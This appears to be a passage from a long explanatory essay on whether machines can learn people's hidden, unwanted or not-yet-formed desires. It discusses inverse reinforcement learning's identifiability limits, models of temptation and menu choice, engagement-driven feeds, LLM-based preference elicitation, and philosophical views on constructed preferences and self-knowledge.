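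That qualifies the reply to Li. Asking his addict gives the machine the information it lacked, but only if it can interpret his answer. The assumption this requires is ordinary, and people could hardly hold a conversation without it, but somebody has to build it into the machine.

Engineers who train AI systems on people's stated preferences face a practical version of this problem. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that such training always assumes some model of how people arrive at their preferences, and that a poor model risks a poor estimate of what they value. They tested whether people could be influenced to express their preferences in a way that fits the model better. This might make the answers easier to interpret, but only by changing how people answer, and the engineers still have to choose the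 model.

### What researchers can recover once they assume a planner

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids the impossibility result by fixing the planner in advance. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which people can do anything but are more likely to do what is better for them. For a single choice about the drug, with V standing for how much the man values each option:

P(takes it) = exp(β × V(take)) ÷ [exp(β × V(take)) + exp(β × V(abstain))]

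The number β is higher for someone who chooses the better option more reliably. Suppose the man takes the drug 90% of the time. This fits a β of 1 if he values taking it about 2.2 more than abstaining, and a β of 2 if the difference is about 1.1. It also fits a β of −1 if he values *abstaining* about 2.2 more. Researchers exclude the last possibility by requiring β to be positive, which is a normative assumption, though few would dispute it.

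Even complete observation would leave some ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem for a closely related model. In that model, however rich the data, behaviour fixes the rewards only up to a set of adjustments that depend on the person's situation and leave the policy unchanged.

This kind of ambiguity is much milder than the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly how much of it remains under each of the three standard models of behaviour. They found that it does no harm while the machine stays in the environment where it learned, but that the machine may go wrong elsewhere. A woman who catches the same bus to the gym every morning may value the gym or the ride, and a machine that gets her onto the bus will please her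 either way. If the bus company changes the route, the machine needs to know which one she values.

They also asked what happens when the assumed planner is slightly wrong, as they think it always will be outside very narrow domains. The standard models tolerate some errors but are extremely sensitive to others, such as errors in the discount factor, the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay. Suppose a cigarette is worth 1 to a smoker and may lead to illness 40 steps later, and the smoker only just decides to light it. A machine that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will infer that the illness is about 1.5 times as bad as the cigarette is good, while one that assumes 0.95 will infer that it is nearly 8 times as bad.

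A good fit wouldn't expose this mistake. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), one standard model can find a reward function for any policy that gives every action some chance, but if people don't behave as the model assumes, that function may not be theirs. Constraints and beliefs cause similar problems. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that if a model leaves something out, the inferred rewards may absorb its effects. A man with no bus stop nearby might then appear to prefer driving. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour also leaves an agent's picture of the world undetermined. For example, someone who swallows a pill may want the drug in it, or may think it's an aspirin.

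Russell has continued to work on the problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, studies a machine watching someone who is still learning how to get what they want. It proves that the machine can reliably infer the person's reward function under some assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible under others.

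Inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful despite this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists have faced the same ambiguity in their models of choice and have dealt with it by making assumptions. They also describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route choice is an easier case because few drivers wish they had different preferences about roads, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

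### Whether ordinary assumptions are enough

Armstrong also made the argument in a post on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter thought the problem was much easier than Armstrong made it sound. The commenter had used a knife to make a sandwich that morning. He argued that a machine could surely reject, from this one example, the perverse reading that he had really wanted to stab himself in the stomach. He suggested that a handful of obvious constraints might rule out the other perverse readings.

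Armstrong agreed that any particular bad reading is easy to exclude, but replied that a vast number of others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He added that anyone who kept adding examples until only the right one was left would in effect be writing out the person's values by hand.

A few assumptions can support many inferences about what a person values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) observes that people's values are connected. If Miriam gets a flu jab, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having flu, without seeing how she behaves when she is ill. The inference assumes that she chooses sensible means to her ends, but a machine that assumes this can use each value it learns to infer others. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports that we can use people's choices in economic games to infer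 the values behind those choices in fine detail, with a realistic measure of uncertainty, if we have a model of how people choose.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about which actions are irrational, including their own, and they hope to teach machines to make the same judgements. Their theorem therefore shows that a machine needs some of the assumptions people use to infer one another's desires, not that machines can never learn what people want.

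In the drug-taker's case, ordinary assumptions rule out the perverse man and the man with no values almost immediately, but they don't so easily distinguish the man who values the drug from the man who is compelled to take it. Friends and relatives of real drug users disagree about this. To settle it, a machine would need more specific assumptions, such as those in models of temptation, or a rule about when to believe what someone says about himself.

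### Looking inside the person

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern what a machine can learn from a policy, and two people with the same policy may have different desires and reasoning. They illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the four tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

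Someone who could inspect the procedure in Alice's head might be able to tell them apart. If the procedure estimates her chances from the cards and calls when her chances are good, she wants the money. If it estimates her chances from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are poor, she wants Bob. Brain measurements could in principle help a machine in the same way.

Even a complete observation would still need interpreting. The poker example works because each part of the procedure has a label, such as "card estimate", but the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Armstrong's post describes a simple agent whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The agent may value pressing the first button, in which case the switch makes it act against its wishes. It may value pressing the second,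 in which case the switch lets it do what it wants. Or the switch may change what it values. Knowing every line of the program doesn't tell us which of these is true.

A brain might contain something much more like a reward function than this agent does. But Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, points out that humans value things in several ways: they have desires and preferences of various kinds, and reward functions too if their brains learn by reinforcement. Finding one of these wouldn't necessarily reveal the others. Frankfurt's three addicts all have the same physical addiction, so a machine that located the craving in each man's brain would still have to find out what he thought of it.

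## The case that machines can infer hidden and unwanted desires

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that to infer people's desires from their actions, a machine needs assumptions about how desires lead to actions. Optimists accept this and think psychology and economics can supply good assumptions. When people fail to do what they want, they usually fail in familiar ways, such as giving in to temptations close at hand. They also sometimes go out of their way to avoid a temptation they don't expect to resist.

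This gives the optimists an answer to Li, who thought that behaviour shows only effective desires. Suppose a man crosses the road every morning to avoid walking past a bakery. He never buys anything, but most people would guess that he wants a pastry and would rather not give in. A machine with a reasonable model of temptation could make the same guess.

### The detour around the donut shop

Programs that infer preferences usually assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that this assumption fails when people keep making the same mistake. If a man smokes every day while wishing to quit, a program might predict his smoking very well and still fail to infer what he values.

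They built their own program around hyperbolic discounting, a model of impatience from psychology. In its simplest form, a reward d days away is worth its full value divided by 1 + d. So $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, and the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. This reversal could not happen if each day's delay removed the same fraction of a reward's value, as the standard models assume.

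People with this kind of impatience can be naive or sophisticated about it. A naive person expects to stick to her plans, while a sophisticated person correctly predicts when she will abandon them. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice and Beth, who are looking for lunch. Both value a meal at the Vegetarian Cafe more than a donut, but the shortest route to the cafe passes a donut shop.

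For example, suppose the cafe is worth 10 and a donut 6, and each step of the walk counts as one unit of delay. The donut shop is four steps away and the cafe is six.

- Alice is naive. At the start, the donut is worth 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 to her and the cafe 10 ÷ 7 = 1.43, so she sets off for the cafe. At the door of the shop, the donut is worth the full 6 and the cafe, now two steps away, only 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3. She goes in.
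- Beth is sophisticated, and knows that she would do the same. A seven-step detour avoids the shop and makes the cafe worth 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25, slightly more than the donut she would otherwise end up eating. She takes the detour.

The program infers Alice's preferences from her walk. If she set out for the cafe and then gave in, she must value the cafe at between 1.4 and 3 times as much as the donut. Below that range she would have planned on a donut from the start, and above it she would have walked past the shop. So a walk that ended at the donut shop is evidence that she prefers the cafe. The real program isn't given in advance how impatient she is, whether she is naive, how randomly she behaves or what she believes about the restaurants. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each of many combinations of these is.

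Evans and colleagues also gave the program three walks by one person, who ate at the donut shop twice and reached the cafe once, by the detour. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that she preferred the cafe. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts and could account for the detour only as random behaviour. Although 0.59 is not much better than a guess, it shows that avoiding the shop once can outweigh eating there twice. The probability rose when the researchers set the program to expect less random behaviour.

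### Whether people read the walks the same way

Since Alice and Beth are imaginary, nobody can check what they really want. Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with those of human judges, assuming that people are good at working out each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

In one experiment, 120 people had seen the character go to the cafe twice and knew the character was well informed about the restaurants. Given several explanations for a new walk, they rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In another experiment, 71 people saw one of the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer donut shop was open, or an ordinary preference for one shop over another. People therefore readily recognised temptation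 when they already knew what the character liked, which is what the machine is supposed to find out.

The remaining experiment used the three walks that had produced the 0.59. Of 50 people, 54% thought the character preferred the cafe. The researchers describe this as a majority that agrees with their model, but they report a margin of error of ±7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The character had eaten at the donut shop twice and at the cafe only once, so the result is better evidence that people don't simply count visits than it is for the program's particular answer.

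Even if the program matched human judges perfectly, it would make the same mistakes they do. Evans and colleagues say the field needs more realistic tests and a standard other than human opinion.

Their program also does not model second-order volitions. It assumes that a person really prefers whatever she would choose if delay made no difference. That is often a sensible guess about which desire she endorses, but a woman who thinks she is too cautious might wish that her impulses won more often. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also shows that, even if we assume people discount hyperbolically, observing their behavior generally reveals too little about their reward function to identify the best policy for them.

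Impatience may not involve temptation. A man might take $100 today because he doubts that anyone will turn up with $110 tomorrow. According to *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), researchers can distinguish temptation from this kind of doubt by finding out whether people would rather commit themselves in advance. People who fear temptation have a reason to do so, while those who are merely uncertain have a reason to keep their options open.

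### What people would rather not have on the menu

Economists have a theory of what such commitments reveal. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) consider a woman who chooses a restaurant in the morning, when she isn't hungry, and a meal at lunchtime, when she is. In the morning she would rather have a vegetarian dish, but she knows she will crave a hamburger by lunch. If she picks a vegetarian restaurant, that choice reveals a craving she would rather not act on, which her choice of meal might not reveal.

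They give each meal x two numbers. The commitment value, u(x), is how much she values it when she can settle the matter in advance. The temptation value, v(x), is how strongly it tempts her at lunchtime. A menu A is then worth:

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here x and y can each be any meal on the menu. At lunch she chooses the meal with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between her judgement and her craving. If she passes up the most tempting meal, the self-control this takes lowers her utility by the difference in v between that meal and the one she eats.

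Suppose a salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 1. The table compares a burger that tempts her moderately with one that tempts her a lot.

| | v(burger) = 3 | v(burger) = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a menu with only salad | 5 | 5 |
| Value of a menu with only a burger | 1 | 1 |
| u + v for the salad | 5 | 5 |
| u + v for the burger | 4 | 7 |
| What she eats when both are on offer | Salad | Burger |
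| Value of the menu with both | 5 − 3 = 2 | 7 − 6 = 1 |

When v(burger) is 3, she eats salad every day, and someone who saw only her lunches could not tell that she wanted a burger. But she would prefer a menu without one, because resisting it lowers her utility by 3. Her choice of restaurant therefore reveals a desire she never acts on, and a machine that kept burgers off her menu would benefit her even though she never orders them.

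When v(burger) is 6, she eats the burger but would still have removed it from the menu that morning, so the burger is an unwanted effective desire. Removing it would also show that she wants to eat salad, although she never does when a burger is on offer. The desires in both disputed cells of the earlier table can therefore show up in behaviour, if someone observes her choice of menu as well as her choice of meal.

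When people choose a restaurant to control which desire they act on at lunch, they come very close to acting on a second-order volition. But a preference for a smaller menu doesn't prove that they have one, because, as *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) notes, a smaller menu can protect people from regret as well as from temptation. A man might prefer a short wine list because he always wishes afterwards that he had ordered a different bottle, and a machine would be wrong to infer that he was trying to drink less.

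Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also assumes what they call Set Betweenness, meaning that if someone likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she likes the combined menu no more than A and no less than B. This rules out anyone who likes the combined menu best because she doesn't know what she will want, and anyone who likes it least, perhaps because she would feel guilty eating a burger when she could have had salad. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation can be more complicated than their model allows, for example if it builds up as more tempting options are added.

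### Testing menu choice in a laboratory

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for people who would remove a temptation they expected to resist. Her participants did a tedious task for money. The temptation was to give up some of their earnings to read a strange personal story written by someone else in the room. They ranked having no access to the story, having the choice to read it, and having to read it. She then used a random procedure to carry out these preferences, so some people who had wanted to remove the temptation had to face it.

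Depending on how strictly she defined the group, 23% to 36% of participants ranked having no access to the story above having the choice to read it, and having the choice above having to read it, which is the pattern for v(burger) = 3. Nearly all of them predicted that they would resist, and when they had the choice, only one read the story, compared with more than 20% of the other participants. People also did somewhat worse at the task when they could read the story, which suggests that resisting it took some effort.

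Toussaert had to ask for these predictions because the ranking alone is ambiguous. A different woman might feel no craving on some days and give in completely on others. If she expects to eat the burger three days out of four, the menu with both meals is worth 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2 to her, the same as it is worth to the woman who always resists at a cost of 3. A machine with data only on their choices of restaurant couldn't tell them apart.

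The experiment is good evidence that menu choice can reveal desires that people don't act on. It is much weaker evidence about unwanted effective desires, because only 2.5% of participants ranked the menus as if they expected to give in and wanted to prevent it. The method also relies on people predicting their own behaviour correctly. Some people who read the story may have wanted to all along, while others may have given in to a temptation they hadn't foreseen, and both groups could have ranked the menus the same way.

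### Potato chips, salad and social media

People rarely choose in advance which options a social media app will offer them, so its operators mostly see what users do once they open it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these operators to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

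Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two systems. System 1 is impulsive. If the current item appeals to it, the user goes straight to the next one. If it doesn't, system 2 looks ahead and decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app. They treat the preferences of system 2 as the user's actual preferences.

Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
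- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants another.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which the researchers call its "moreishness".

On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items. After that, system 1 keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and brings no benefit. So, for anyone who uses the app:

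Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The next table shows four possible feeds, with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items wanted | Items watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| As moreish as users will accept | 0.75 | 8/9 | 4 | 12 | 0 |

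Making the feed more interesting doubles both session length and the user's welfare, while making it more moreish doubles session length but halves welfare. The operator can't tell from session lengths alone which change has happened. If the operator keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions grow until p passes 8/9. Using the app would then leave the user worse off than staying away, and the user abruptly quits.

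Content that appeals to system 1 may also be more valuable to system 2, so moreishness isn't always harmful. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed isn't the best one for users, it must either be more moreish than the best feed or hold users' interest for longer with less valuable items. A long series of instructional videos does the latter when one short video would have been enough. Engagement is a good guide to welfare when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable.

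The problem arises even if the platform isn't trying to make money. The model assumes an operator who cares only about users' welfare, and the researchers point out that a browser plug-in working entirely for the user would have the same problem if it saw only the user's behaviour. A preference-maximising machine with the same limited information would also have this problem.

They suggest that a small survey can help operators interpret a very large amount of behaviour. If people say they wanted to watch four items but were recorded watching eight, the excess of four must equal p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8. Operators could also compare satisfaction with session length. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably valuable but too moreish.

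The calculation assumes that people know how much they wanted to watch. The model also assumes that system 2 correctly predicts whether a visit will be worthwhile, so it does not cover a man who opens the app every night and is worse off every time. His decision to open the app may be as impulsive as the scrolling that follows.

### Asking in conversation

People who take a survey usually all get the same questions, whereas a language model can choose its next question based on the last answer. This may help a system like Li's news app, which had no way to determine which subject to ask about.

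In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues trained a model to ask general questions first and then more specific ones. They took written profiles of people's tastes in films and removed one piece of information at a time, from the most specific to the most general. For each piece, another model wrote a question that would recover it. The trained model learned to ask such questions in the opposite order, asking about genres before directors, for example. With up to ten questions, training raised the model's score for rebuilding the profiles from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, a measure of how much two texts overlap.

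But another language model, rather than a real person, answered the questions. It looked up its answers in the profile, which a language model had written from the real user's past film ratings. If the profile didn't contain an answer, the simulated user had no preference. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to ask efficiently about tastes already implicit in the records, but not whether its questions would uncover a desire missing from them.

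In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let real people correct the machine's conclusions. When someone chooses between two options that differ in many ways, it is hard to know which difference mattered. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, and probably doesn't care that Brown comes first in the alphabet. A language model first identified ten considerations that might matter, such as privacy in a moral dilemma or emotional depth in a film. Participants then made 20 choices, and after each one, some of them saw the system's inferences in plain language and could correct them.

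The researchers tested this on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. The system predicted unseen choices more accurately when limited to the ten considerations than when using ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting people correct the system by keeping or removing each inference raised accuracy by another 4.5 points for dilemmas but didn't improve it for films. Letting them rate each consideration on a five-point scale instead raised it by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films.

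In the films condition with no improvement, people still preferred the corrected description of their tastes. They may have been wrong about themselves, or they may have been describing the tastes they would like to have. In the second case, the system had learned something about their second-order desires that the test did not measure. Predicting what people will choose is a good test of whether a machine has found their effective desires, but a poor test of whether it has found the desires they want to be effective, since someone who keeps choosing comedies may sincerely wish he watched more documentaries.

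In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tried to get people to think harder before they answered. In one study, they asked 21 people what it meant for a simulated agent to behave respectfully while picking apples near other agents' orchards. After participants commented on a few varied examples, a language model guessed which features they were relying on, suggested others to consider, and prompted them to respond. It then prompted them to discuss an example it was particularly uncertain about. The other study used the same method with nine people and dilemmas about self-driving cars.

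In the apple study, the resulting system matched people's later judgements 68% of the time, after adjusting for one answer being more common, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective dialogue. In the driving study, the figures were 65% and 53%. The studies were small and used GPT-3.5, which was already old, so current models might do better. But a simple neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own judgements did better than the conversational system in the driving study, reaching 79%.

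Both studies measured success by people's considered judgements about an agent, not by how those people behaved themselves. That makes the studies more relevant to endorsed desires than a test of film choices. But some participants changed their definition of respect after seeing the features the language model suggested, so the system partly shaped the views it was recording.

### People who never resist

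Many of these methods work best when people struggle with temptation, because the struggle leaves evidence. For example, Beth takes a detour, and the woman who craves burgers picks a vegetarian restaurant. Someone who always gives in and never tries to avoid temptation leaves much less evidence.

Sometimes this happens because people understand themselves too well. If there were no detour, Beth would know she couldn't get past the donut shop. Unless she valued the cafe enough to resist, she would go straight for a donut, and an observer would think she liked donuts best. Other people, like Alice, don't expect temptation, so they don't try to avoid it. An observer might see Alice change course, but she would never choose a restaurant because it had no burgers.

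Methods that rely on commitment have a further problem. Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, argues that menus themselves can be tempting. A dieter who looks forward to possibly having a burger may choose the restaurant that serves one, even though he knows he would be better off elsewhere. Noor gives the example of people with alcohol or heroin addictions who want treatment but don't keep taking the drugs that would help them abstain. A machine that inferred they were content because they failed to commit would be badly wrong.

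Noor proposes looking at choices between rewards that are both far in the future. In experiments, people often prefer $20 now to $30 in a month, but prefer $30 in two months to $20 in one. If temptation weakens with delay, a person's choice should come closer to their own view of what is best as both options move further into the future. So even if the regular donut eater has never resisted temptation, a machine could look for his view of what is best by asking him to order his lunch for a day three months from now.

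Looking at choices people make well in advance is probably the most promising behavioural method for detecting unwanted desires in people who never resist them, but it fails if distance doesn't weaken the desire. An unwilling addict might order next year's supply today because he expects to be addicted then and dreads being without the drug. Distant choices can also be too easy. A man may order a salad for a day in March because doing so requires no restraint now and he likes to think of himself as someone who eats salad.

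The machine could ask the donut eater whether he is happy with his lunches. He may be content, or he may have given up trying to change, and an honest answer would show which. But he may also be what Frankfurt calls a wanton, at least about lunch. Then he has no second-order volition for the machine to discover, although he may form one when it asks.

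## The case that there is no complete set of desires to capture

If the donut eater has no view about his cravings until a machine asks him, there was no earlier view for the machine to miss. Some psychologists and philosophers think a great many desires are like this. If they are right, Li and his critics are both wrong to assume that the desires already exist.

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) argues that people often form their preferences when they are asked for them. He illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the evidence about people's preferences best fits the third umpire's view.

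### Two bets of equal value

Some of that evidence comes from the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets in chips worth 25 cents each. One pair was:

- **Safer bet:** an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- **Riskier bet:** a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets pay an average of 9 chips, which is (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) ÷ 12 for the safer one and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) ÷ 12 for the riskier one.

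When people chose between the two bets, about half took each one. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% priced the riskier one higher, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer one. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down enough, whereas people making a choice focus more on their chances of winning.

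This inconsistency can be expensive. Suppose a man values the safer bet at 8 chips and the riskier one at 14, but would rather have the safer one. Someone could sell him the riskier bet for 14 chips, let him swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for 8. He would be 6 chips poorer without having played either bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings as applied to economics. They tested 13 objections, including that people had behaved oddly because psychologists were running the experiment, but the reversals persisted.

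Slovic describes a similar reversal over road safety. When people chose between two programmes, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive. Researchers used their answers to infer which programme they would have chosen, and only 4% of these inferred choices favoured the one that saved more lives.

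A machine that asked people to choose would therefore reach a very different conclusion from one that asked them to balance the figures. Researchers traced most reversals between bets to people "overpricing" the riskier one, but this only means that their prices were high compared with their choices, not that the choices were right. Slovic concludes that people facing complex decisions construct their preferences as they answer, rather than reading them off a "master list", and that the method of asking affects the result.

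If Slovic is right, a person may have no ranking of the two bets until a question prompts one. This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which allows that one of the many reward functions compatible with a person's behaviour is really theirs.

### Asking people what they intend

If people construct preferences while answering questions, the questions might also change what they do later. Psychologists call this the question–behaviour effect.

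Godin, Germain and colleagues (2014), in *Promoting the Return of Lapsed Blood Donors*, looked for the effect in 7,000 people in Quebec who had given blood before but not in the previous two years. They randomly divided them into seven groups, sent one nothing, and posted a different short questionnaire to each of the others. The simplest had six items about giving blood in the next six months, such as whether the person intended to or would try to. The researchers then checked the blood agency's records to see who registered to donate.

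After 15 months, 27.3% of those who received the simplest questionnaire had registered at least once, compared with 24.9% of those who received nothing. Some groups also answered questions about how much they would regret not donating or whether donating was a matter of principle, but none of these additions worked significantly better than asking about intentions alone. Only 23% of the questionnaires came back, so any effect of answering was probably diluted. However, the comparison group received no letter, and a letter about giving blood may remind people to do it even without a question.

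Other studies have had mixed results. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found a small average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The effect was larger for easy or socially desirable behaviour. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found an effect of only 0.06 across 43 trials, and signs that studies finding no effect were less likely to be published. There was no detectable effect in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance. Miles and colleagues still think the effect is probably real, but small and inconsistent.

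Even a large effect wouldn't show that questions create desires. A lapsed donor may have wanted to give blood all along but not thought about it for two years. One prominent explanation is that a question brings an existing attitude to mind, although Wood and colleagues found little support for this or the main alternatives. The reversals between choices and prices are much better evidence that people construct preferences.

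### What an ideal interpreter could know

Whether a desire can exist before anyone finds it depends partly on what a desire is. Interpretivists think that you have a desire if someone who knew all the relevant facts would attribute it to you in making the best sense of you. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. The interpreter looks for the account that makes Karl most reasonable, given the life he has led. Donald Davidson held a similar view and thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a person means and believes.

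Lewis's interpreter assumes, for example, that people generally act sensibly to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann think a machine has to add this assumption to its observations, while an interpretivist thinks it is part of what it means to want something. On the interpretivist's view, a man who takes a drug at every opportunity can't secretly hate it and always act against his own desires, because that is a bad interpretation of him.

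On this view, no desire is hidden in principle, but there may sometimes be no fact about what a person desires. A woman might choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. She may prefer the safer bet and be bad at setting prices, or prefer the riskier one and lose her nerve when choosing. If both interpretations fit everything else about her equally well, there is no further fact about which bet she prefers. Davidson thought such indeterminacy was often harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Lewis doubted that it could go very deep. If two radically different interpretations of the same person met every known requirement, he would conclude that philosophers hadn't yet found all the requirements.

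Realists think desires are inner states, which usually affect behaviour but don't have to. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who care a great deal about the weather but can't act and have no disposition to. If such creatures are possible, a desire can exist without ever affecting behaviour.

This would give Li an example he lacks, a desire that no amount of watching or asking could reveal. A brain scan might still reveal it, but only if someone knew which brain state was the desire. Researchers usually learn what brain states mean by comparing them with what people say and do. They couldn't do that for a desire that never affected either, so it could stay hidden permanently. Such a desire would be very unusual, though, since even the man on the couch who wants to go to the gym would say so if someone asked.

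### Making up one's mind

If a friend asks whether you want to move to Lisbon, you will probably think about the rent, the work and whether you could learn Portuguese. You are unlikely to review evidence of your past behaviour, as you might if the question were about somebody else. Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people often find out what they think or want by making up their minds about it. On his view, a person's word about their own mind has special authority because they settle the matter, not because they have observed themselves more closely than anyone else has.

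Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to quit. If the gambler treats his resolution as one more fact about his psychology, it looks weak beside all the resolutions he has broken. A machine might reasonably predict that he will gamble again. Even with that prediction, he still has to decide whether to stand by his resolution.

Casey Doyle applies this idea to AI in *Listening to algorithms* (2024), arguing that there is something inappropriate about letting a machine investigate your own mind for you. According to Brown, one of Doyle's examples is the Amazon Halo, a wristband that estimated its wearer's emotions from their tone of voice. It would be odd to announce that you were angry on the basis of your wristband's reading. Doyle compares this to convicting a defendant from statistics about similar people. In both cases, we feel entitled to be treated as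 exceptions to generalisations about groups we belong to. The argument applies only to people who accept the machine's estimate without weighing it against anything else they know.

The wristband might be right, though, since people are sometimes angry while denying it. People also can't settle every desire by thinking it over. Nobody decides to be hungry, and Frankfurt's unwilling addict made up his mind long ago but still has his craving. Moran's argument is most convincing for desires that rest on reasons, including many second-order volitions. A machine may be able to detect a craving much as any observer would, but it can't detect a volition that the person hasn't yet formed.

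Mireille Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, argues more broadly that the right to privacy should protect what is "uncountable, incalculable or incomputable" about a person. She thinks that human identity takes shape in relation to other people and to the technology around us, and that its indeterminacy is productive. In mathematics, an incomputable function is one that no program can calculate for every input, but Hildebrandt's argument is legal and philosophical, and it depends on people's identities never being finally settled. That is a good reason to doubt that any profile of a person could be complete, but much of what a machine needs to know, such as whether someone likes coffee in the morning, doesn't require a complete profile.

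### Finding a desire or helping to make one

Brown describes people who learned something about themselves from recommender systems. One is Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Another is Hao, an imaginary man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. He and his wife have long known that he is bisexual, but it has never played much part in his life. He notices how much of his feed is aimed at LGBTQ+ people, concludes that he must behave like them online, and begins to want to present himself as part of that community and explore his bisexuality.

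House's story can naturally be read as one in which the software found a desire, since the recommendations helped her recognise something about herself. Hao, however, already knew that he was attracted to men. His desire to explore that attraction arose while he was thinking about his feed, so the recommender seems to have helped create it.

Brown thinks self-discovery and self-creation are compatible. He imagines an unhappy lawyer who realises that she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. In a sense she constructs this desire after the conversation. But to construct one that suits her, she needs to know things about herself that were already true, such as whom she likes spending time with and what sort of challenges she enjoys.

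Brown also defends House and Hao against Doyle's objection. They used the software's recommendations to raise questions about themselves, which they then had to answer, rather than simply believing what the software seemed to imply. He adds that it can be rational to learn from statistics about similar people. Someone deciding whether to have a child might reasonably ask how parenthood has turned out for people like them.

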